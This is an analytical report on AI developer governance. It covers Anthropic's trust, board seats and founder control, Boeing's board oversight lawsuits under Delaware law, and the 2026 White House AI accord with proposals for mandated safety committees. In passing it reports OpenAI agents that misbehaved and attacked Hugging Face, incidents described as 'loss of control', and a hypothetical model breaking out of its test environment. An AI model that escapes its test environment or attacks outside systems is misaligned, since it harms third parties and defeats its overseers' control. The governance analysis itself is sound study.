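The exemption changed who can exercise the committee's power over the seventh seat. The committee would have that power even if every member were independent. Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons for wanting Daniela Amodei on the committee, since a company's president usually knows what skills its board lacks, but she is also one of the people the seventh director would oversee.

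There is also some tension in how Anthropic counts the seats. When it claims the exemption, it counts the seventh seat as the trust's, because the trust needs that seat to elect a majority, but the trust cannot fill it alone. The company can reply that Nasdaq's test is about votes and that only the trust votes for the seventh director. Anthropic could avoid the question by giving up the exemption and leaving the decision to independent directors.

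### If the trust wanted to replace the chief executive

Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei is taking unacceptable risks and should be replaced, but the three directors elected by other shareholders want to keep him. Based on the board's membership in October 2026, those three would be Amodei himself, his sister and Razavi.

Only Anthropic's board, not its trustees, can replace the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

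The trustees must persuade directors to support the dismissal, because directors owe their duties to the company and are not allowed to simply take orders from the people who elected them. If one of the three directors under the trust's sole control disagreed, the trustees could replace that director and try again, but this would take time and warn management. Once all three supported the dismissal, the result would depend on the seventh seat.

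| Seventh director | Vote on replacing the chief executive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the trust's three directors | 4 to 3 | He is replaced |
| Sides with the shareholders' three directors | 3 to 4 | He stays |
| Seat is empty | 3 to 3 | He stays |

If the seventh director opposed the dismissal, the trustees could try to appoint someone else to the seat. But they would need the nominating committee's consent, so they might have to ask Daniela Amodei to help remove a director who was protecting her brother's job. She would have a conflict of interest, and a court might examine her decision closely. The trustees could not count on a quick ruling, since the Ben & Jerry's directors had a strong contract and still spent years in litigation.

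Conflicts of interest could also change the vote. A chief executive would normally stay out of a vote on his own dismissal, but that would leave six directors, and the trust's three would still be one short of a majority. If his sister also stayed out, five directors would remain and the trust's three could win. She might insist on voting, though, because Delaware law does not automatically bar a director with a conflict from doing so.

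A successful vote to remove Dario Amodei as CEO would not remove him from the board. Directors cannot remove a fellow director, and the founders' Class F share could keep him in his seat. The new CEO would report to a board that included both Amodei and his sister, the company's president.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. The 2026 charter makes a sudden dismissal of the chief executive less likely, because at least one person whom the trust cannot choose alone must support it. This protects the company from trustees who act rashly or on bad information, but it also protects a chief executive who should be dismissed and has the seventh director's confidence.

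### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

Even if the trust got its way, the founders might be able to reverse the decision. thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees would presumably do this by voting their Class E stock, which carries votes only on special matters.

loops had found no way for other shareholders to override the trust in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September. That is not necessarily a contradiction, because Class E stock did not exist yet. Anthropic's filing says that it would authorise the class when the public offering was complete.

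The new route changes who controls the override. Before the listing, an override required either large majorities of both the founders' stock and outside investors' stock, or a combined vote of 85%. If the combined vote were the only remaining route, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of all Class A votes, so they would have to win over much of the investing public. An employee vote would let them avoid that, although how easily would depend on the majority it required.

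This undermines part of the original argument for an override, which the trust's designers, and later Fried and Reiter, saw as protection for investors against overzealous trustees. If the power now belongs to founders and employees, investors who think the trustees are damaging the company must persuade its management and staff to act, and those who think only the trustees restrain management have no vote to defend them with.

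According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, so someone who has pledged $10 million of stock would have roughly ten times the votes of someone who has pledged $1 million. The rule gives the most influence to employees who have given up the most personal profit, who may also care more than average about the company's mission. But early employees with large holdings can pledge more than recent recruits, and charities that expect to receive Anthropic stock still benefit when its price rises.

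Requiring the employees' agreement is a real check on the founders. Staff who run safety tests could refuse to help management overrule trustees who had acted on those tests. But the check is likely to be weakest in a dispute over a popular chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman in 2023, when they had no formal vote but a large financial interest in his return. Anthropic's employees would have a similar interest and, it appears, a lawful way to act on it.

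The override may matter more as a threat than in actual use. In the example above, trustees who expected to lose a vote of founders and employees might never try to replace the chief executive. They might still try if they thought the evidence would persuade the staff, so they have a reason to make their case inside the company before acting.

### When the founders leave

The founders' special share can expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E stock without paying for it. The process takes at least 540 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

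Five of the seven founders would have to leave before the countdown could start. If four left, the remaining three would keep the 50.1%, and under the ordinary majority rule any two of them could decide how to vote it. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the three, they could decide every general shareholder vote by themselves. The structure is therefore less collective than it first appears, because departures would concentrate the founders' power in fewer people before ending it.

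After the Class F share expires, the holders of Class A stock will choose the directors who do not belong to the trust. The trust will keep its Class T stock and the attached rights. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic then, but he expects the share to expire well after the "singularity", when AI systems improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict the results. If he is right, the founders will still be in control when Anthropic makes its most dangerous decisions.

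The end of Class F stock also changes how long directors serve. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, which will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies adopted such staggered boards mainly to slow hostile takeovers, and most large American companies have since switched to electing every director annually.

A staggered board adds only modest protection as long as the trust elects a majority. Someone who bought most of the Class A stock could win at most three of the seven seats, however long they waited. If those three seats were in different groups, winning them all would take three annual elections.

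The staggered board would matter much more if the trust lost its powers as well. Seven seats would divide into groups of three, two and two. A buyer with a majority of the votes could win at most three seats at the first annual election, and would have to wait another year for a majority of the board. The buyer could not simply dismiss the remaining directors, because under Delaware law shareholders can ordinarily remove directors on a staggered board only for cause.

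Allowing removal only for cause would be a problem for the trust if the rule applied to the trust's own directors, who hold the Class T seats. The trustees' main defence against a captured director is their power to replace that director at any time. If they had to prove misconduct or wait for a three-year term to end, the director could approve several generations of models in the meantime. Exempting Class T directors from the rule would solve this.

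Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone outside the trust acquires the Class T stock. Its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these would leave the new directors a great deal of discretion, as they do at any public benefit corporation.

### The safety and risk committee

A safety committee with its own powers could partly offset the trust's weakness on the full board. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust elected both, and the founders' side has no vote on the committee.

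Its authority is less clear than its membership. The Standard's account of the filing names the two directors but mentions no power to delay or block a model. Without a specific grant of power, Narasimhan and Liddell could question staff and make recommendations, but they would need two other directors to vote with them for the board to stop a release. By contrast, OpenAI's SSC has a contractual right to approve safety decisions, backed by two attorneys general.

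If the committee had the power to block releases, either of its two members could prevent it from blocking one, because a majority of two is two. Neither director is an AI safety specialist, so even one who had not been captured might sincerely accept management's view that a model was safe. Adding an AI safety researcher would give the committee a third vote and someone better able to question the staff's conclusions.

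A power granted by the board would be fairly secure while both sides voted as blocs. The founders' side has three votes and would need four to revoke it, so the seventh director would again decide. This seat count helps the trust, whose three directors cannot force the board to adopt a new safety measure but can preserve an existing one unless the seventh director sides with the founders. They would gain more from a binding rule adopted while the board agrees than from the same rule proposed during a crisis.

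### The company's case for founder control

Anthropic argues that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI in 2020 to build a company that gave more weight to safety, and all seven were still at Anthropic in 2026. If public investors could vote them out, a fund that wanted faster releases could buy shares and campaign for directors who supported them.

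Anthropic warns investors in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit notes that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit purpose. Anyone who buys the stock after reading this warning has weaker grounds to complain about such decisions, much as Unilever did after agreeing to an independent board at Ben & Jerry's.

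Founder control at Anthropic also depends less on one person than it does at Meta or SpaceX. Dario Amodei cannot direct the Class F share alone, and three colleagues who agreed with him could later vote against him. Seven people who have worked together for years may share blind spots, but they can still find that they disagree.

The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which gives some support to the claim that money will not drive their decisions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some stock options. At the $83 offer price given in an investor guide also called *Anthropic IPO*, each holding is worth about $20 billion. A founder who gave away 80% would keep about $4 billion, and would still gain or lose $40 million each time the share price moved by 1%.

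The main weakness of Anthropic's argument is that it supports protecting the founders from investors, not from the trust. The trustees own no shares and do not want faster releases to raise the share price. The founders' control of three seats would already stop investors from taking over the board. Letting a committee that includes a founder reject the seventh director requires a different justification, such as the danger that a few trustees with little technical knowledge might wreck the company. Given what happened at OpenAI in 2023, that danger is real. But independent directors could guard against it just as well, without giving an executive a say over who oversees her.

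### Criticism of the structure

thezvi's sharpest complaint is about what the trust is for. In his view it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the backgrounds of its trustees support him. They could be very good at noticing dishonesty or mismanagement, and still fail to notice that a safety test was badly designed. He also thinks that the filing plays down both the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

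Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point, because it cannot make the directors' everyday decisions. Trustees who disagree with those decisions have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". The trust can remove three of the seven directors by itself.

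Gadinis is more positive about Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. He compares Anthropic with Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed considerations other than price. At Anthropic, however, the same freedom would also protect directors who balanced safety against profit the way management preferred.

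Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether AI companies will rethink some of their safeguards as competition grows, including from Chinese open-source models with fewer restrictions. She also worries that people who spend their careers in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe that whatever they build is good for humanity. A ban on owning shares could not prevent that form of capture, which is an argument for choosing a seventh director from outside the industry.

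Other founder-controlled companies give some reason for concern. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at its annual meetings. Like those shareholders, who could not outvote Zuckerberg, Anthropic's investors could not outvote its founders. Anthropic's trust can at least put three directors on its board to raise similar warnings.

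Investors have a financial reason to care about a disaster, but even well-informed investors would want less caution than the public would, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. IBTimes Australia, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic warned of a "catastrophic AI-related incident" whose damages could be too large to insure. If an accident did several trillion dollars of harm, most of the loss would fall on people who had never invested in Anthropic.

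Gadinis expects the listing itself to help, because a public company must disclose more and answer continuing questions from analysts and investors. He thinks this could be as powerful as the formal structure. The listing would be more useful for safety if Anthropic also disclosed who occupies the seventh seat, who else sits on the nominating committee, and whether the committee has ever refused one of the trust's candidates. A refusal would be the earliest visible sign of disagreement between the founders and the trustees, and it might be the only one, because an empty seat favours the founders.

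## Boeing's safety directors and the liability of board members

Anthropic's trustees can dismiss three of the company's directors for neglecting safety. Most companies have no safety body with that power, and a lawsuit is one of the few threats to a board that pays too little attention to safety. Boeing's shareholders sued after two of its planes crashed, and got more safety expertise onto its board.

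### What Boeing's board did not monitor

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, software that relied on a single sensor forced the plane's nose down. Boeing later estimated its costs at more than $20 billion, and pension funds in New York and Colorado sued its directors on the company's behalf.

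In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, described what the funds had found in Boeing's records. None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk, never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety from the start of the plane's development until regulators grounded it. Employees' safety complaints went to middle managers and had no route to the board.

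The first crash changed little about how Boeing's board oversaw safety. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, waited a week before emailing the directors about it. They held their first call about it 25 days after the crash, and attendance was optional. At their December meeting, they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own, and the second plane crashed two weeks later.

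Minutes and agendas showed what the board had not discussed, but an email from Arthur Collins, a director and one of the defendants, was more direct evidence. Five days after the second crash, he proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He later recalled that the board of Medtronic, a medical device company where he had served, began every meeting with product safety. Zurn treated his emails as evidence that Boeing's directors knew what they should have been doing, so Collins's attempt to improve oversight helped the case against him.

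### When poor oversight becomes bad faith

Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for a business decision that turns out badly. An oversight claim instead accuses them of failing to pay attention. It is also called a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about illegal payments at Caremark, a health-care company. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about wrongdoing reaches them. He also called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

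In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court limited these claims to cases where the directors never set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job, so even severe carelessness is not enough.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how shareholders could meet this standard without an admission of bad faith. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) explains that food safety was "mission critical" for a company with a single product, yet the board had no food safety committee and received no regular reports on the subject. The minutes recorded no discussion of food safety, although managers were receiving positive tests for listeria. The court inferred bad faith from how little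 the board had done. Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not show that its directors were monitoring safety themselves.

Zurn found Boeing's case "remarkably similar" and let the claim against its directors proceed. At that stage she had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true, and they were never tested at trial.

### The settlement

The parties settled in November 2021. Insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, of which up to $29.7 million would go to the shareholders' lawyers, according to Carrier Management (2021). OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021) reported that no director had to pay anything, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The payment was about 1% of the $22.5 billion in costs that Boeing had estimated by 2020.

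The changes to the board may have mattered more than the money. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by one of the funds' law firms, lists the main terms:

- Boeing would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and at least three directors would have such expertise.
- An ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns for at least five years.
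- The chief safety officer would have to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which Boeing had created in 2019.
- The chief executive could no longer chair the board.

Three directors make up a quarter of a twelve-member board. The settlement specified what these directors must know, but Boeing's board could still nominate them and its shareholders still elected them, so these were not reserved seats. The arrangement addressed the board's ignorance of engineering, but its members still depended on the same people for reappointment.

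### The door-plug failure

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that the panel, called a door plug, was missing the four bolts that should have held it in place. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts for a repair and not put them back. They kept no record of the removal and closed the panel without a quality inspection.

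The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also faults the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts. The NTSB's chair said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News. A separate FAA audit identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. The Justice Department concluded Boeing had broken an agreement it made after the crashes to avoid prosecution.

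The board had nevertheless changed a great deal. By the time of the door-plug failure, it discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee met within a day of the failure, and an inspection of the factory followed within two weeks.

But some problems that reached the board persisted, such as workers incorrectly certifying that they had completed a manufacturing step. A 2023 report to the audit committee said that these errors had held steady since 2021, and that efforts to reduce them had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement".

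The accident is strong evidence that expert directors, a safety committee and frequent reports cannot guarantee safe manufacturing by themselves, but much weaker evidence that the reforms failed, because nobody knows how many accidents they prevented. Boeing had also replaced many experienced workers during the pandemic, which would have made any board's task harder. At an AI company, a safety committee could read every summary of a model's test results without learning that engineers had skipped a test.

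### The second lawsuit

Shareholders sued again after the door-plug failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes their theory that companies should face stiffer liability if they fail again after promising reform. The shareholders accused the board of ignoring dozens of "red flags" about Boeing's factories.

The same judge, Zurn, dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). She noted that the shareholders had spent 95 pages reciting reports the board had received. She thought that treating all of them as red flags would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern problems similar to those that later caused the harm. Many of the reports covered general hazards of building aircraft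 and usually described what managers were doing about them.

Zurn also distinguished legal risk from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but they have wide discretion over lawful but risky decisions, such as how fast to build planes. The board had sometimes delayed production increases, which made it harder to argue that directors had knowingly put profit ahead of safety.

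*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reflects one common reading of the decision. A critic could say that the decision lets a board protect itself by collecting reports, whether or not they lead to safer planes. A defender could reply that directors would ask for fewer reports if each one could be used against them. Both points have some merit, but the decision does not protect every board that receives reports. In January 2026, another Delaware judge let a claim proceed against directors and officers of the property company eXp World Holdings over their response to credible reports of sexual assault. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* notes that a superficial response to such reports may not be enough.

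### Charter clauses, indemnity and insurance

A Delaware company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies' charters include this protection. Shareholders seeking damages for oversight failures like Boeing's must therefore prove bad faith, which is much harder to show than carelessness.

The company can also indemnify its directors, which means covering their costs. If an outsider sues them, it can generally pay their legal fees and any damages, provided they acted in good faith. If shareholders sue on the company's behalf, it can ordinarily pay the legal fees but not the damages, because the damages are owed to the company itself.

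Insurance covers this gap. ISS's *Investors await Boeing 737 Max settlement* quotes the agreement as requiring payment "by the Insurers on behalf of Defendants to Boeing". Directors' policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion often applies only after a final judgment. Defendants and shareholders therefore both have a strong reason to settle before trial, since insurers might not pay if the shareholders won.

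### Oversight claims at AI companies

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). Shareholders would have a good argument that safety is as central to a company that sells little except AI models as food safety was to Blue Bell. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so shareholders would struggle to show that the companies' boards had no oversight system at all. Such committees are becoming more common. *Recent Developments for Directors* (Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee.

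A claim that directors ignored warnings would depend largely on what the law requires. If releasing a risky model is legal, a court would probably treat it as a business risk. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, makes that outcome less certain because it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Directors who knew their company was violating its framework could no longer call the matter a business judgment. Safety legislation can therefore strengthen a safety director's position even if it never mentions boards.

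Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw several warnings, much as Boeing's managers knew of problems that never reached the board. If no OpenAI director knew of the warnings, it would be hard to show that the directors consciously ignored them. The directors now know about the attack, so a second break-in of the same kind would expose them to a much stronger claim unless they had made a real effort to prevent it.

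Shareholders bring an oversight claim to recover the company's losses, not the public's. The crashes cost Boeing billions, which gave its shareholders losses to sue over. If an AI model did great harm to outsiders but cost its developer little, the directors would have little to fear from this kind of lawsuit.

Three recent lawsuits reflect this focus on financial harm, and none of the plaintiffs accuses a board of failing to stop a dangerous model. In August 2026 a shareholder sued Apple's leaders over the use of copyrighted material to develop AI (Konnath 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). A similar suit in November concerned Alphabet's training data (Eslinger 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). The suit against Oracle's board concerns spending on data centres (Corso 2026, *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout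 Risks*).

Microsoft's leaders also face a suit, over a licensing deal with the start-up Inflection AI. According to Adlin (2026), in *Microsoft Heads Face Derivative Action Over Inflection AI Deal*, investors claim that the deal was meant to rescue Bill Gates and Reid Hoffman from a bad investment. The suit alleges favouritism rather than a failure of oversight. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, where courts had not decided by December 2026 whether to recognise oversight claims, according to Beresford Booth. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, passed a law in 2025 that lets some companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the stock from suing on the company's behalf.

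### Who can enforce a public benefit

Delaware law protects directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic when they make an informed and disinterested balancing decision, and it defines "disinterested" generously. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict in a balancing decision, unless it would also create one at an ordinary corporation. A director whose shares would gain millions from a launch can therefore claim the protection. If a director without a conflict fails to balance properly, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so. This allows the charter to excuse the director from damages, though shareholders could still ask a court to block the decision.

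The minimum stake that shareholders need to enforce the balancing duty is much harder to reach at a private company than at a listed one. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, the required 2% was worth about $17 billion, although shareholders can combine their holdings and the OpenAI Foundation easily qualifies alone. Anthropic is now listed, so $2 million of its stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Many employees and ordinary investment funds could therefore qualify. Delaware sets no such minimum for an ordinary oversight claim.

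People harmed by an AI system cannot enforce the balance the PBC statute requires, because directors owe the public no duty under it. They could still sue the company for compensation, claiming negligence or a defective product, but that lawsuit could not require the board to weigh the public's interests differently. The attorneys general's agreements with OpenAI are an exception, and Delaware's PBC law does not provide a similar one for other companies.

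Anyone who wants safety to be enforceable has to put an enforcement right in the charter or a contract. A safety organisation could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock and sue, but it would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were uninformed or made a decision that no sensible person would approve.

### Does expertise increase a director's exposure?

Delaware courts do not hold expert directors to a higher standard in oversight cases just because they are experts. The Court of Chancery said so in 2009 when it dismissed oversight claims over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. But bad faith depends on what a director knew, so an AI researcher would find it harder than a retired banker to claim not to have understood an alarming test result.

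In 2004 the same court held a director of Emerging Communications, a telecommunications company, personally liable for approving a buyout at an unfair price. He was an investment adviser who specialised in the industry, and the judge concluded that this gave him strong reason to know the price was too low. The case suggests that expert directors should speak up when they see a problem their colleagues might miss. It does not show that a safety expert would be liable for an accident, because it concerned a sale to the company's controlling shareholder.

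A documented warning can protect the safety expert and put pressure on the other directors. Suppose a safety director tells the board in writing that a model has repeatedly broken out of its test environment, and that further tests would violate the company's published framework. If the other directors ignore the warning, they can no longer say they didn't know. If they order new safeguards that later fail, they probably won't be liable, because Delaware courts ask whether they made a good-faith effort. The law therefore gives them a reason to act on the warning, but not necessarily to choose safeguards that work.

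The warning needs to be specific. "This model could be dangerous" resembles the general risks that Zurn dismissed in 2026. A warning that names a breach and a date by which the board must act would be much harder to dismiss. The expert should also follow up, because a director who gives one warning and then approves the next three launches without comment has created evidence of knowledge but little evidence of trying to act on it.

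### The 2025 amendments to Delaware law

Where a director records a warning has also mattered more since March 2025, when Delaware's Senate Bill 21 narrowed shareholders' right to demand certain company records before they sue. Shareholders built both Boeing cases on records obtained this way. They can usually get board minutes and the papers given to the board, but emails only in limited circumstances, such as when the company has no proper minutes.

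Today, Boeing's shareholders would find it harder to get emails like Collins's before suing. A safety director who wants a warning to have legal consequences should therefore ask the board to record it in the minutes. A board that plans to respond to the warning has its own reason to agree. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised directors to document their safety oversight in records that shareholders could obtain. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) gives similar advice after the second case, which Boeing's directors won largely because their records showed that they had paid attention.

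The same bill made it easier for companies to defend deals with insiders. At a listed company, courts must now give extra weight to the board's finding that a director is independent under stock-exchange rules. This makes it harder to challenge the independence of directors whose social or business ties fall outside those rules. The bill does not change the bad-faith standard for oversight. Shareholders argued that it unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's powers, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*.

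### What directors may tell the body that appointed them

A safety director may also want to warn the organisation that put them on the board. Directors must normally keep board information confidential, but Delaware courts make some allowance for directors whom a particular shareholder has placed there, so a director's freedom to share information depends heavily on how they got the seat.

In *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024), the Court of Chancery stopped the investor Carl Icahn's funds from using legally privileged material they had received from a director of the biotechnology company Illumina. The director worked for Icahn and had won his seat in a contested election with Icahn's support. But Icahn had no contractual right to the seat and too few votes to fill it alone. A shareholder with such a right, or with enough votes, can generally receive what its director receives if it keeps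 the information confidential.

Anthropic's trust probably belongs in the favoured group because it elects directors with its own special shares. A safety organisation whose candidate won through proxy access or a universal proxy card probably would not, but it could ask the company for a written agreement on what the director may share and with whom. The company could still withhold some information once its interests and the organisation's openly conflicted, for instance if the organisation were preparing to sue.

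None of this allows the director or the organisation to publish what they learn. If the company appears to have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about a safety incident, the director can report it to the SEC, whose rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports.

### Does liability deter good candidates?

Companies often argue that fear of lawsuits keeps capable people off boards. This sounds especially plausible for AI safety directors. A university researcher may have a modest income and no experience of corporate litigation, and would be joining the board because the company's products might cause a disaster.

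However, outside directors very rarely pay damages themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal fees from their own pockets. The best known followed the collapses of Enron, where ten directors paid $13 million between them, and WorldCom, where twelve paid about $25 million. The risk is greatest when a company is insolvent and its insurance is too small. Otherwise, the paper concludes, directors mainly risk their time, peace of mind and reputation. Boeing's directors also paid nothing in their settlement, although it followed one of the costliest safety failures in corporate history.

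Their data end in 2005, and a catastrophic AI accident could create the conditions they considered dangerous. Anthropic has warned investors that damages from such an accident might exceed any available insurance. If the company went bankrupt, it could no longer cover its directors' legal fees, and its creditors would have a strong reason to sue them. A separate insurance policy reserved for outside directors would reduce this risk, because neither the company nor its executives could use up the money first.

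There is little sign so far that candidates are refusing board seats. Thompson and colleagues report that boards are adding directors with AI expertise, and Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board despite his public concerns about losing control of AI, though neither fact shows how many others refused. A candidate who knows the evidence has more reason to worry about being outvoted, or about losing future board seats after a public dissent, than about paying damages.

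The same evidence weakens the case for relying on lawsuits to keep directors careful. If insurers pay and courts excuse almost any honest effort, the risk of liability will lead a board to hold meetings and keep records, but will rarely lead it to give up a profitable launch.

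## The 2026 White House accord and proposals to require safety directors

A government could require safety oversight directly instead of relying on lawsuits, but the US government has so far only reached a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes a promise of an independent board committee at each company.

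### What the companies promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord therefore leaves out a major developer whose shareholders could elect a safety director without a founder's consent.

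Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check them as well. Finally, the company will "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from the staff and auditors and ensure any problems are fixed, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

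This remit covers more than a veto over releases would, because the controls also apply during training. Such a committee would have had grounds to be told about OpenAI's misbehaving agents before they attacked Hugging Face. But the clause does not let the committee stop a test or block a launch, and it would find it hard to ensure that problems are fixed without the power to order fixes.

The company chooses the committee's members, in practice through its board. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can decide every board election, the directors he elects would choose which of them oversee the safety of the company's models. The clause requires the committee to be independent, but does not define independence, set a number of members or require any knowledge of AI. A board could give the job to its existing audit committee, whose members already count as independent under stock-exchange rules.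 OpenAI could name its SSC, and Anthropic its safety and risk committee.

A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord. Hindustan Times describes the accord as not legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". By contrast, California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can compel OpenAI to answer those allegations, but nobody can sue a signatory simply for not setting up a committee.

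The accord could still affect lawsuits indirectly. If an external evaluator reported that a safeguard had failed, the committee's directors would have the kind of specific warning that matters in an oversight case. A company that falsely told investors it was keeping its promises could also face a securities claim.

The signatories will meet regularly to develop common standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is for now no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so companies can choose both their evaluators and the tests. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not named members or explained how it would work. The accord also leaves open the possibility that its four layers will become law.

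The clearest step to carry out the accord concerns outside evaluators rather than boards. In November, OpenAI said its agreements with four organisations to assess its models supported its commitments under the accord.

### A mandatory safety committee

If legislators wrote the accord's fourth layer into law, they would have to decide who sits on the committee. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board-level AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all AI safety experts from universities, AI laboratories or other private organisations.

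The committee would draw on experts inside and outside the company to keep up with the risks of its AI. It would recommend safety rules to the full board, require periodic audits, and set up a structure to hold management to the rules. Because the committee would only recommend the rules, a majority of the board could reject them.

Fan and Nguyen say the special structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are full of conflicts of interest. They cite the resignations of OpenAI safety researchers in May 2024 as a sign that combining a nonprofit with a business had not worked there. They argue that a mandatory committee would let AI companies return to an ordinary board that treats safety as a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders".

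The proposal does not change who elects directors, so a controlling founder could still elect all three experts and replace any who caused trouble. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade group, could publish a list of willing candidates. This would help start-ups find people, but it would also give an investors' organisation a role in finding the directors who are supposed to restrain investors. The committee would add more protection if it worked alongside a body like Anthropic's trust than if it replaced one.

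They address the objection that the directors would cost start-ups money they need to build models in a very competitive market, and reply that three directors are not too onerous given what is at stake. That is surely right for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The shortage of candidates may be a bigger obstacle. Few people are experts in AI safety, and many of them have worked for, or received funding from, the companies they would oversee.

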